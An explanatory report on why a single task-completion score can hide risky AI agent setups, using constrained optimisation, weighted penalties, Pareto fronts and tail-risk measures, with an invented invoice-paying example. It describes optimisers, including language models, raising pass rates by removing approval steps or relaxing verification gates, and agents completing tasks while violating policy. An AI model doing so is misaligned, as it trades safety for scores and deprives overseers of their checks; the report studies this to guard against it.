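# How a single performance score can hide unsafe AI configurations

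## Configurations, quality scores and risk constraints

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in forms or sending messages, and reads each result before choosing the next step. Much of the system's software lies outside the model. This software supplies instructions and tools, controls which actions are allowed, and checks the work. Developers change it all the time, and they usually judge a change by how many test tasks the agent then completes. But some of this software is there to prevent harm, and an agent can often complete more tasks without it. Removing these safeguards may therefore raise the number of completed tasks while making accidents more common, and anyone who looks only at that number will mistake the change for an improvement.

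### The system and its parts

Engineers call the software around the model the *harness*, though some papers call it the *scaffold*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. It starts from the formula "agent = model + harness" and counts safety controls as part of the harness. *HGM-Dual* (2026) writes the harness as a triple (P, T, W) of prompts, tools and workflow, and changes the triple while keeping the model's parameters fixed. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) cite an audit of the coding agent Claude Code which estimated that about 98.4% of its code was harness, including permission gates, and about 1.6% was the logic of the AI's decisions.

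The boundary between a model and its harness is not quite settled. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, but then lists the choice of model among the harness's parts. This report therefore uses a wider term, *configuration*, for one complete setup of a system: its model, prompts, tools, checks and the order in which they run. A *component* is one replaceable part of a configuration, such as a planner, a tool or a checker. Sengupta and Wang treat a configuration as a series of settings, each of which is an on/off flag, a numerical threshold or a choice from a few options. Their coding agent has about 40 settings, which allow more than a trillion configurations. Fully testing one configuration takes about two hours, and their budget allowed roughly ten tests a week.

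A *safety component* is a component meant to prevent harm, such as an approval step or an output filter. The agent that Sengupta and Wang tuned has three in a row: a check against fixed policy, a second language model (the "guardian") that assesses the risk of an action, and a prompt that asks the user for permission. The guardian belongs to the same family of switches as the agent's memory and productivity features, though Sengupta and Wang did not change it in their experiments.

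Adjusting such a switch is not wrong in itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission tiers and human-review gates, along with retrieval strategies and memory policies, among the things engineers should measure and revise, and it gives badly matched permissions as one reason coding agents fail. An approval step that keeps stopping harmless actions is defective. To tell whether a given step is defective in this way, engineers need a second measurement that shows what the step prevents.

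### Quality, violations and risk

*Quality* means how well the system does its task, most often the share of tasks it completes. In the vocabulary that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses for agent tests, a *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, a *trial* is one attempt at it, and a *grader* is the logic that scores the attempt. Since a model's output varies from run to run, each task gets several trials. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, define the expected score of a harness H in the same spirit:

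score(H) = E over tasks x, and over runs τ of H on x, of V(τ, x)

The quality score is an average over many tasks and runs. For each sampled task x, the agent produces a run τ, which the grader V marks between 0 and 1. V takes in the whole run, so in principle it could deduct marks for a dangerous step, but the usual practice is cruder. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agent evaluation centres on the mean rate of task success, which counts both a harmless formatting error and a deleted file simply as failures.

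A *violation* is an action or outcome that breaks a stated safety rule. *SkillHarness* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, defines it as an action or output that contradicts a rule in the benchmark's safety policy. It records violations separately from task completion, which matters because an agent can easily finish a task while breaking a rule. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that retrieves an outdated supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company has not approved, so the task looks complete. The same pattern appears in tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of web agents working under a written policy on safe actions, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a policy violation.

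The simplest summary of violations is a rate. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) averages violations over N runs and recommends also reporting how often a person had to intervene. It counts manual approvals as interventions, so removing an approval step lowers the second figure, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for greater competence.

*Risk* is how often violations occur, weighted by severity where the source does so. Rabanser and colleagues use the classical product from safety engineering:

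risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

One scheme gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and counts only the worst violation in each run. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of its runs then has a risk of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 5% of its runs. Choosing these weights means judging that four runs with low-severity violations are as bad as one run with a high-severity violation. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) instead uses only two levels of severity and keeps separate tallies for tool use, resource access and information flow.

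### Why developers want one number

A developer who measures both quality and risk has two numbers per configuration, and two numbers often fail to produce a ranking. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide for engineering teams, gives an example. Classifier A has 95% precision (the share of its positive labels that are right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it finds), while classifier B has 98% and 85%, so neither is clearly better. A has the higher F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, at 92.4% to B's 91.0%. A single score like this lets a team that tries dozens of ideas compare them immediately. It also reveals changes too small to notice by using an app, such as a rise in accuracy from 95.0% to 95.1%. Ng writes that much of a system's progress consists of dozens of such steps.

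Release decisions also encourage the use of a single score. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use a handful to decide whether to ship, and would ideally use just one. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) advises combining several measures into one criterion. Good test results can also outweigh people's doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT on the strength of such results, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

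Agent developers have adopted the same habit. Sengupta and Wang describe teams that add a feature, run an ablation (an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes), read a few tables of pass rates, and "ship or revert". This can work well, as their own tuning shows. In one round they made two smaller changes and added a gate, at which a second call to the model reviews the agent's draft answer and may rewrite it. The agent's passes fell from 17 of 89 tasks to 13, which is not a large drop, since they estimate the noise at about three passes either way. The runs showed that most of the gate's revisions had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they switched it off in the next round. That was a sound decision, because the gate's only purpose was to raise the pass rate. But the table would have looked the same if the gate had been an approval step that lost four passes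 and prevented a handful of disasters.

The *optimiser* that makes these choices is any procedure, human or automatic, that tries configurations and keeps those that score best. Ursekar and colleagues use language models as optimisers. The models may edit, add or delete files in the harness, except for a small protected set, and they aim for the largest gain in the expected score. The formal statement of that aim limits only the cost of the search. Restrictions that must hold whatever the optimiser does, such as limits on network access, are in the test environment, which the optimiser cannot change. It can change or delete a safety component inside the harness unless someone puts that component among the protected files.

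Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmony Harness* that existing methods for evolving harnesses optimise a single score, such as the pass rate, and that a harness may raise this rate by relaxing a verification gate. They also found that on tests of secure programming, better harnesses often improved both function and security, so the two do not always conflict and evaluators need to test whether they do.

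### Limits on risk

A team can maximise one metric while setting limits on others. Ng advises a team that cares about both accuracy and speed to accept any running time up to 100 milliseconds and then maximise accuracy. If three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 92% and 95%, and only the last exceeds the limit, at 1,500 milliseconds, the team picks the one with 92%. Dmitriev and colleagues describe similar "guardrail" metrics at Microsoft, where a new feature may generally slow a web page only slightly.

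A *risk constraint* applies this idea to harm. It is a rule that excludes configurations or actions whose risk is above a limit, and the limit is the *risk budget*, for instance violations in at most 2% of runs. For a choice among configurations c with budget b, the problem becomes:

maximise quality(c), subject to risk(c) ≤ b

Such a rule can reduce the number of completed tasks, because it may exclude the configuration with the highest quality. Rabanser and colleagues still prefer it to including safety in their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

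A "safety" constraint does not necessarily concern harm. *HARBOR* has a safety constraint that requires only that the pass rate stay above a baseline minus a small margin. A configuration that passed more tests than the baseline by skipping every approval would satisfy it.

### An invented example: paying invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The case and its figures are invented. In each run, the agent receives one invoice, finds the matching purchase order, enters a payment and marks the invoice as settled. It has two safety components. An invoice checker compares the amount, invoice number and bank account with the company's records and holds back any invoice that does not match. An approval step then requires someone in the finance department to confirm the payment before any money is sent.

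The grader counts a task as completed if the books show the invoice settled by the end of the day. A violation is a payment to an account not on file for the supplier, a second payment of the same invoice, or a payment above what the purchase order allows. Every violation counts equally. Skipping the approval is not a violation in itself, so the same rules apply whether or not a configuration includes that step. The developers run the agent 1,000 times in each of five configurations.

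| Configuration | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: all checks on | 780 | 10 | 775 |
| B: approval step removed | 850 | 60 | 800 |
| C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 880 | 150 | 740 |
| D: stops whenever unsure | 400 | 4 | 397 |
| E: approval only above a set amount | 790 | 30 | 770 |

The middle column of figures covers all runs, finished or not. In C, 140 of the 880 completed tasks involved a violation, and 10 more violations happened in runs that never settled the invoice, perhaps because the money went to a stranger's account. Dividing the last column by the number of runs gives the *safe-success rate*, which is 77.5% for A.

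Suppose the team sees only the first column, as it would on an ordinary leaderboard. The order is C, B, E, A, D, and C leads A by 100 tasks. A better model, or a fix to how the agent reads scanned documents, could have produced the same increase from 780 to 880. The column doesn't show that C has fifteen times as many violations as A. If any configuration looks broken, it is D, which ranks last but has the fewest violations.

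The invoice example raises three questions that also apply to other agents. Why does the score rise when a safety component is removed, and is that rise inevitable? Why doesn't the score reflect the added risk, even when one bad payment costs far more than an unpaid bill? What would the developers have to measure, and over how many runs, to detect that risk before money is lost?

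## Why the best attainable score rises when a constraint is removed

The invoice agent's score rose partly because removing a risk constraint gives developers more configurations to choose from. They can still choose every configuration the constraint allowed, so the best score they can reach cannot fall. Whether it rises, and by how much, depends on how well the newly allowed configurations score.

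### Binding and slack constraints

Let Q(x) be the quality of configuration x, R(x) its risk and b the risk budget. The best attainable quality within the budget is

V(b) = max Q(x), subject to R(x) ≤ b

If the budget rises from b to a larger b′, any configuration with R(x) ≤ b also has R(x) ≤ b′. The best configuration under b is therefore still available, so V(b′) ≥ V(b). Removing the constraint has the same effect as raising the budget until it excludes no configurations.

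The argument also applies to a rule about components. If the company requires a person to approve every payment, the rule excludes B, C and E, and the best remaining score is A's 78.0%. Without the rule, the best score is C's 88.0%. But the proof covers only the best score in each set, so a particular configuration won't necessarily improve when someone removes its approval step. An agent that relies on a checker to catch its mistakes may well do worse without it.

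A constraint is *binding* if removing it raises the maximum, and *slack* if removing it leaves the maximum unchanged. For the invoice agent, a budget of 2% is binding because it excludes three configurations that complete more tasks than A. A budget of 20% is slack because even C has violations in only 15% of runs. Textbooks often call a constraint binding when the best allowed configuration uses the whole budget. The two definitions can differ when there are few configurations. A uses only half of the 2% budget, but removing that budget still raises the maximum.

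### The price of a constraint

The *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, measures how fast V(b) rises as the budget grows. To derive it, replace the limit with a charge of λ per unit of risk and pick the configuration with the highest Q(x) − λR(x). Suppose that for some λ ≥ 0 the winner, x*, has a risk of exactly b. Since nothing beats x* after the charge, every configuration x satisfies

Q(x) ≤ Q(x*) + λ(R(x) − b)

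If R(x) ≤ b, the last term is zero or negative, so no configuration within the budget has higher quality than x*. That means x* also solves the original problem, and Q(x*) = V(b). Applying the inequality to the best configuration under some other budget b′ then gives

V(b′) − V(b) ≤ λ(b′ − b)

Slightly increasing the budget therefore gains at most λ in quality per unit of extra risk, and slightly reducing it loses at least λ per unit of risk removed. If V has a slope at b, that slope equals λ, so the multiplier is the quality gained per unit of extra risk allowed. A slack constraint has a multiplier of zero.

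In the invoice table, going from A to B raises completion by 7 points and violations by 5, which is 7/5 = 1.4 more completed invoices for each extra run with a violation. If the score subtracts 1 point for each point of violations, B scores higher, with 85 − 6 = 79 against A's 78 − 1 = 77. If it subtracts 2, A scores higher, with 78 − 2 = 76 against B's 85 − 12 = 73. The two tie if it subtracts 1.4.

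With five separate configurations, V(b) is a step function, so 1.4 is only an average over one step. It becomes exact if the company can mix configurations by randomly sending some invoices through A and the rest through B. With 60% through A and 40% through B, the agent completes 80.8% of tasks with violations in 3% of runs, compared with 79.0% for E at the same violation rate.

Mixing also means that the slope of V, the quality gained per unit of added risk budget, falls or stays the same as the budget grows. A half-and-half mix of the best configurations under two budgets has the average of their risks and the average of their qualities, so V at the midpoint is at least as high as the average of V at the two budgets. For the invoice agent, the slope is about 63 between D and A, 1.4 between A and B, and 0.33 between B and C.

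With a stricter limit, the company completes 1.4 fewer invoices for each wrong payment it avoids. This figure doesn't measure how much harm a wrong payment does. If that harm outweighs the benefit of 1.4 completed invoices, moving from A to B leaves the company worse off, even though the score rises by 7 points.

### Limits on cost over a series of actions

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and a risky early step may pay off or do harm much later. Reinforcement learning trains agents for such tasks by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, so as to collect more reward in total. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second number, a cost for unsafe behaviour, and caps its expected total:

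maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit. The policy replaces the configuration x, and d replaces the budget b. The policies that keep the cost within the limit are a subset of all policies, so the same proof applies.

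*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to build in safety. It argued against subtracting a fixed penalty for unsafe steps from the reward, because a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will meet a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

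Many constrained learners search for the right penalty during training, and that penalty is the multiplier. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows when the policy exceeds its cost budget, so unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. A simple version of the update, with a step size η, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

When the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks, and it reaches zero if the cost stays there. The adjustment tends to overshoot. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, the costs of learners of this type swung visibly above and below the limit during training.

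### Rewards and costs in the benchmarks

Ray and colleagues tested their proposal in Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments. A robot has to reach places, press buttons or push a box while it avoids danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. They set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. PPO, a widely used learner, ignored unsafe steps. PPO-Lagrangian, the same learner with an adjustable multiplier, earned only 24% of PPO's reward on average, but it exceeded the limit by less than 3% of the amount PPO did. It kept 35% of PPO's reward in the environments with fewer hazards and 13% in those with more.

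These figures don't measure how often safety and performance conflict elsewhere, because Ray and colleagues wanted tasks in which they do and included unconstrained learners partly to confirm it. The averages also include failures to learn. On a four-legged robot, PPO learned to walk, while PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward. There may well be a safe way of walking that PPO-Lagrangian did not find, in which case some of the lost reward was attainable under the constraint.

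Later benchmarks also report reward and cost separately. On the speed-limited tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the engine of the video game Doom, so agents must learn from images. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) returns to simulated robots, with a simulator fast enough to train each learner ten times on every task. The table compares PPO with a safer learner on five of these tasks. Rewards are comparable only within a row, and the cost limit in CRAX is 25.

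| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | Safer learner | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| HASARD, Remedy Rush, level 1 | 50.8 | 52.4 | PPOPID | 38.2 | 4.9 |
| CRAX, Reacher Reach, level 1 | 205.9 | 84.8 | PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2 | 23.9 |
| CRAX, Humanoid Height, level 1 | 5,230 | 20.2 | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 6.4 |
| CRAX, Point Goal, level 2 | 30.0 | 97.3 | FOCOPS | 73.3 | 24.6 |
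| HASARD, Armament Burden, level 2 | 4.2 | 99.6 | PPOCost | 7.6 | 6.2 |

In Remedy Rush and Reacher Reach, the constrained agents earned less reward, as expected. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. PPOPID, which has a steadier rule for adjusting λ, cut the cost by nine-tenths but lost a quarter of the reward. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target without crossing hazards on the table, and PPO-Lagrangian lost half its reward.

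Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on the CRAX tasks with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. As in the invoice example, tightening the limit reduces performance more when the limit is already strict.

### The best configuration and the one a search finds

V(b) is the quality of the best possible configuration. A real search returns only the best one it finds, so the difference between two searches may have little to do with the constraint. In Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian scores about 106 points lower than PPO. But FOCOPS, a constrained learner that restricts how far each update can move the policy, scored 149.4 within the same limit, which cuts the gap to about 57. A third method, PPOSauté, scored 176.6 at a cost of only 6.2, but just 24.8 in a separate set of three training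 runs with the same settings. Comparing any one pair of learners therefore gives a very rough estimate of how much the constraint lowers the best attainable score.

The cost limit appears to be slack in Humanoid Height, a task in which a simulated humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. PPO stayed within the limit although its training did not enforce it. Imposing the limit should therefore not lower the best attainable reward, yet PPO-Lagrangian earned only about half of PPO's reward. A constrained version of another learner, SAC, earned 4,988, close to PPO's 5,230. It is still uncertain that the limit is slack, because SAC exceeded it when trained without a constraint, and whether a constraint looks slack depends on which policies the learners have found.

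In Point Goal, a robot moves between targets while avoiding hazards, and at level 2 FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's reward at a quarter of the cost. This is consistent with the proof, because the policy FOCOPS found was also available to PPO. The unconstrained maximum is therefore at least the 73.3 that FOCOPS earned, and PPO fell far short of it. FOCOPS may have earned more because half of the hazards at this level are solid obstacles, so a robot that avoids them also gets stuck less often. But the constraint may not explain the gap, since FOCOPS differs from PPO in other ways too, and PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained method closest to PPO, earned only 16.7 on the same task.

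Ordinary tuning can affect reward more than the constraint does. In CRAX's box-pushing task, PPO earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 228, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general training setting, the cap on how much one update can change the policy, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81.2 with its cost still just under 25. They did not retune the unconstrained PPO, which might have improved as well. Still, anyone who compared the two learners at their default settings would have blamed the cost limit for a loss of reward that came largely from tuning.

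Sometimes safe behaviour directly helps with the task. In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and carries them back to its starting point, and carrying too much slows it down and incurs a cost. PPOCost, which subtracts costs from the reward, earned 7.6 on level 2, compared with 4.2 for PPO. These results are an exception to Tomilin and colleagues' own statement that PPO sets the upper bound on reward in all of HASARD's environments. People do not reach the best attainable score either. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a constrained learner that had a higher average reward and a lower average cost than the human baseline in several HASARD settings. Some searches over agent configurations also found higher quality after researchers gave them a second objective.

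A constraint can also hold a search back when it does not exclude the best configuration. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) studies problems in which trying an unsafe option does lasting damage, such as breaking a machine or injuring a patient. The search is allowed a limited number of unsafe trials, often zero, and stops when they run out. In the paper's test problems, an option is unsafe if its quality falls below a threshold, so the best option is always safe. But on one of the two test functions, a high enough threshold splits the safe options into separate regions. A search that starts in the wrong region and takes only small steps cannot reach the best option without trying unsafe ones. The paper notes that users may reasonably prefer an optimiser that ends with a worse result after fewer unsafe trials.

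A limit on the final policy does not prevent this kind of harm during training. On a CRAX task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, the learner P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, below the budget of 25. Averaged over all of training, however, its cost exceeded the budget by more than 25.

### When a heavier penalty does not lower the cost

If a search really did find the best configuration every time, raising the charge on risk could never increase the risk. Let x₁ be the winner under a charge λ₁ and x₂ the winner under a larger charge λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own charge:

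Q(x₁) − λ₁R(x₁) ≥ Q(x₂) − λ₁R(x₂)

Q(x₂) − λ₂R(x₂) ≥ Q(x₁) − λ₂R(x₁)

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) ≥ 0, so x₂ is no riskier than x₁. The first inequality then implies that x₂'s quality is no higher than x₁'s. As a developer gradually increases the penalty λ, risk and quality should both fall or stay level.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less orderly result. The paper's controller estimates each possible action's chance of causing a safety violation in the near future. It discards actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and if none passes, it takes the least risky one. When choosing among the actions that pass, it uses optimistic reward forecasts for those that look safe and pessimistic forecasts for those that look risky. During training, a penalty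 proportional to the estimated risk also reduces the reward.

On a robot navigation task, this controller earned about half of PPO's reward (5.4 against 11.4) at a third of the cost (37 against 110). Several standard constrained learners did worse than PPO on both measures. For example, FOCOPS earned 2.3 at an average cost of 309, with very large variation between runs.

The controller also managed insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. It kept adults' blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PPO, so here the additional caution coincided with a better result. But the adults also spent more time with dangerously low blood sugar, 4.2% compared with 2.2%. Adolescents did better on both measures. Each group had ten simulated patients, and results varied widely among them, so none of these differences is very reliable.

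Liu and colleagues then varied the weight of the risk penalty from 0 to 1 while keeping their other settings fixed. Neither reward nor cost rose or fell steadily. With no penalty, cost was relatively high and reward only moderate. Weights between 0.05 and 0.20 gave some of the best combinations of reward and cost, and a weight of 0.85 favoured low cost.

Their explanation is that the penalty affects only the training reward, while the filter on risky actions stays on throughout. That seems incomplete, because the inequalities above hold for any fixed set of policies, including the set left after filtering. But this controller's filter is not fixed, because it relies on risk estimates that the controller learns over time. The penalty also applies to estimated near-term risk, which can differ from the cost the agent incurs, and training only approximates the best policy. A developer who increases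 a penalty therefore has to measure the cost again, because it may have gone up.

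## How averages and weighted sums hide risk

Many agent scores include no measure of risk, so they cannot penalize it. A score that does include risk can still hide it, because completed tasks can offset violations, an average can obscure a rare disaster, and many harmless tasks can lower the violation rate.

### Leaving risk out

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure autonomous agents, looks at benchmarks such as SWE-bench (coding) and τ-bench (customer service). It notes that a pass or fail on these tasks leaves out information an insurer would need, including the value of the assets at stake and the size of rare large losses. An agent that issues a correct refund gets the same mark whether it had access to one account or a million.

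Safety benchmarks often leave out task performance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 core benchmarks report only safety. On such a benchmark, the invoice agent's configuration D, which stops whenever it is unsure, would rank first, and the results would not show that it completes only 40% of its tasks. Combining a quality figure from one benchmark with a safety figure from another doesn't reveal the trade-off either, because the figures come from different tasks and perhaps different configurations.

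Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Including it in the average would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster of the highest severity in 1% of runs, and no other harm, has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts, those disasters would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a tiny improvement in how the agent handles rephrased instructions would cancel that out. But keeping safety separate only helps readers who look at both scores. The safety score is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a few disasters or many minor violations lowered it.

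### Letting completed tasks make up for violations

A simple way to include risk is to subtract a fixed charge for it, with the completion rate Q and the violation rate R in percentage points:

score = Q − wR

The weight w is the number of completed invoices that one violation cancels out. The winner depends on w as follows:

| Weight w | Winner | Tasks completed | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
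| below 1/3 | C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| 1/3 to 1.4 | B: approval step removed | 85.0% | 6.0% |
| 1.4 to about 63 | A: all checks on | 78.0% | 1.0% |
| above about 63 | D: stops whenever unsure | 40.0% | 0.4% |

The boundaries are the slopes between neighbouring configurations, since two neighbours tie when w equals the quality gained per unit of added risk.

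Choosing w is therefore a safety decision. If a developer lowers w from 2 to 1, the winner changes from A to B and the violation rate rises from 1% to 6%. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement, as raising a limit does, but looks like routine tuning. With a written limit of 2%, someone would have to raise it to 6% before deploying B, and colleagues could object.

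One way to set w is to estimate costs. Suppose an unfinished invoice costs the company $50 in staff time and a wrong payment costs $500. Then w is 10 and A wins. If a wrong payment costs $5,000, w is 100 and D wins, even though it looks broken on an ordinary leaderboard. Over 1,000 runs, D costs 600 × $50 + 4 × $5,000 = $50,000, while A costs 220 × $50 + 10 × $5,000 = $61,000. C, which leads on completed tasks, costs $756,000.

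A team that has a target for risk but no cost estimate may need a lot of trial and error to find the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an earlier example in which the aim was to train a neural network that uses at most half of its parameters, without removing many more than necessary. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs. The invoice agent has a similar problem, because every weight from 1.4 to 63 gives the same violation rate, but weights just below or above that range give very different rates.

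### A configuration that no weight selects

Configuration E, which asks for approval only above a set amount, never ranks first. It completes 79.0% of tasks and has violations in 3.0% of runs. No other configuration does better on both measures, since A and D complete fewer tasks and B and C have more violations. Under a risk budget of 4%, E would be the best choice.

E beats A only if 79 − 3w > 78 − w, which means w < 0.5. It beats B only if 79 − 3w > 85 − 6w, which means w > 2. No weight satisfies both conditions, and E comes closest at w = 1.4, where it trails both by 1.8 points.

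On a graph with violation rate on the horizontal axis and completion rate on the vertical axis, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope w. The winner is the last configuration this line touches as it slides upwards. The line joining A and B is at 80.8% completion where the violation rate is 3%, so E lies 1.8 points below it. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes E before it reaches at least one of A and B, so E never has the highest score.

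The configurations that no other configuration beats on both quality and risk form the *trade-off curve*, or Pareto front. A weighted sum can only select the points that a string would touch if it were pulled tight over the curve from above. If the curve has dents, which makes it non-convex, a weighted sum can never select the points inside them. If the whole curve bends inwards, it can select only the two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains.

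Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the goal is to make cos x as small as possible for an angle x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = 30°, where cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. Any c below 1 gives x = 90°, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Any c above 1 gives x = 0°, where cos x is 1, its worst possible value. The Lagrange multiplier at the correct answer is about 0.58, but using it as a fixed penalty still gives 90°. Ramirez and colleagues did reach 30° with a method that adjusts the multiplier as it runs, once they damped the adjustments enough.

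Dents also arise by chance. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2011) studied points scattered evenly at random over a square. It proved that, for large numbers of points, weighted sums can reach only between 1/2 and 5/6 of the points on the trade-off curve on average. In its simulations, the share was about 0.7. Agent configurations are not random points in a square, so this figure may not apply to them. Still, a team that compares dozens of configurations should expect a few to be like E.

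The company doesn't need E if it can randomly mix A and B, because the mix completes more tasks at the same violation rate. But it may not want to tell its auditors that payments were chosen at random for a person to check. If it must use a single configuration, E is the best one for any risk budget from 3% up to just below 6%, but maximizing a weighted sum will never select it.

Other formulas can select E. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev score, which multiplies an option's shortfall from an ideal on each measure by a weight and keeps only the largest result. Lower scores are better. Suppose the ideal is 88% completion with no violations, and violations count double. E falls short by 9 points on completion and by 2 × 3 = 6 on violations, so its score is 9. A scores 10, B 12, C 30 and D 48, so E has the best score. Someone still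 has to choose the weights and the ideal, just as a team that multiplies quality by a safety factor has to choose the exact formula.

### Rare disasters and the worst runs

So far every violation has counted equally. This probably makes E look less safe than it is, because its approval step checks the largest payments. Measuring losses in dollars would help, but a mean can still hide rare, large losses. Suppose a steady agent loses $10 in each of 1,000 runs, while an erratic agent loses $10,000 in one run and nothing in the other 999. Both have a mean loss of $10. Over the worst 1% of runs (ten runs), the steady agent's mean loss is still $10, but the erratic agent's is $1,000.

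Finance has two standard measures of such tails. For a loss L and a tail share α, such as 1%, they are:

VaR_α = the smallest q for which P(L ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

CVaR_α = the average of L over the worst share α of runs

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the largest loss after setting aside the worst fraction α of runs. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in those worst runs. At α = 1%, VaR is $10 for the steady agent and $0 for the erratic agent, because 99.9% of the erratic agent's runs lose nothing. The erratic agent therefore looks safer by VaR but riskier by CVaR, which is $1,000 for the erratic agent and $10 for the steady one.

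Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate both measures at once:

CVaR_α = the minimum over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / α }

For the erratic agent, any a between $0 and $10,000 gives a + (10,000 − a)/1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 + 0.9a. This is smallest at a = $0, which is the VaR, and its value there, $1,000, is the CVaR. Their proof assumes that losses vary smoothly, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers losses that jump from one value to another, as these do.

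Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. The same can happen with agents. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.8% chance of losing $10,000. Each has a 1% VaR of $0, but the chance that at least one of them loses the money is about 1.6%, so their combined VaR is $10,000. Each has a CVaR of $8,000, and their combined CVaR is about $10,060, which is less than the $16,000 sum. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with CVaR (under the name "expected shortfall") in its market risk rules to capture tail losses better.

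CVaR is of little use if the developers record only whether a violation happened. If a violation counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the CVaR is p/α when the violation rate p is below the tail share α, and 1 otherwise. With a tail share of 5%, A scores 0.2 and E scores 0.6, but B and C both score 1, although C has two and a half times as many violations as B.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean when the share of runs that fall short of the best possible outcome is smaller than the tail share. Even with dollar losses, CVaR may therefore not show how severe the rarest failures are. One $10,000 loss in 1,000 runs gives the same 1% CVaR as ten $1,000 losses in 1,000 runs. The 0.1% CVaR would distinguish them, but estimating it reliably takes many more runs.

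Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a tail limit to language-model agents while they work. Before each step, their system samples several possible outputs and estimates how dangerous each would be. It then compares a weighted average of the highest estimates with what remains of the task's risk budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent must try a different action, and after several failed attempts it stops. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, more attacks succeeded with all four language models in the comparison. Part of the increase may come from a looser limit, because the average over all the samples is never higher than the average over the worst ones, so more steps would fit within the same budget.

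### Choosing chains of agents by their tail risk

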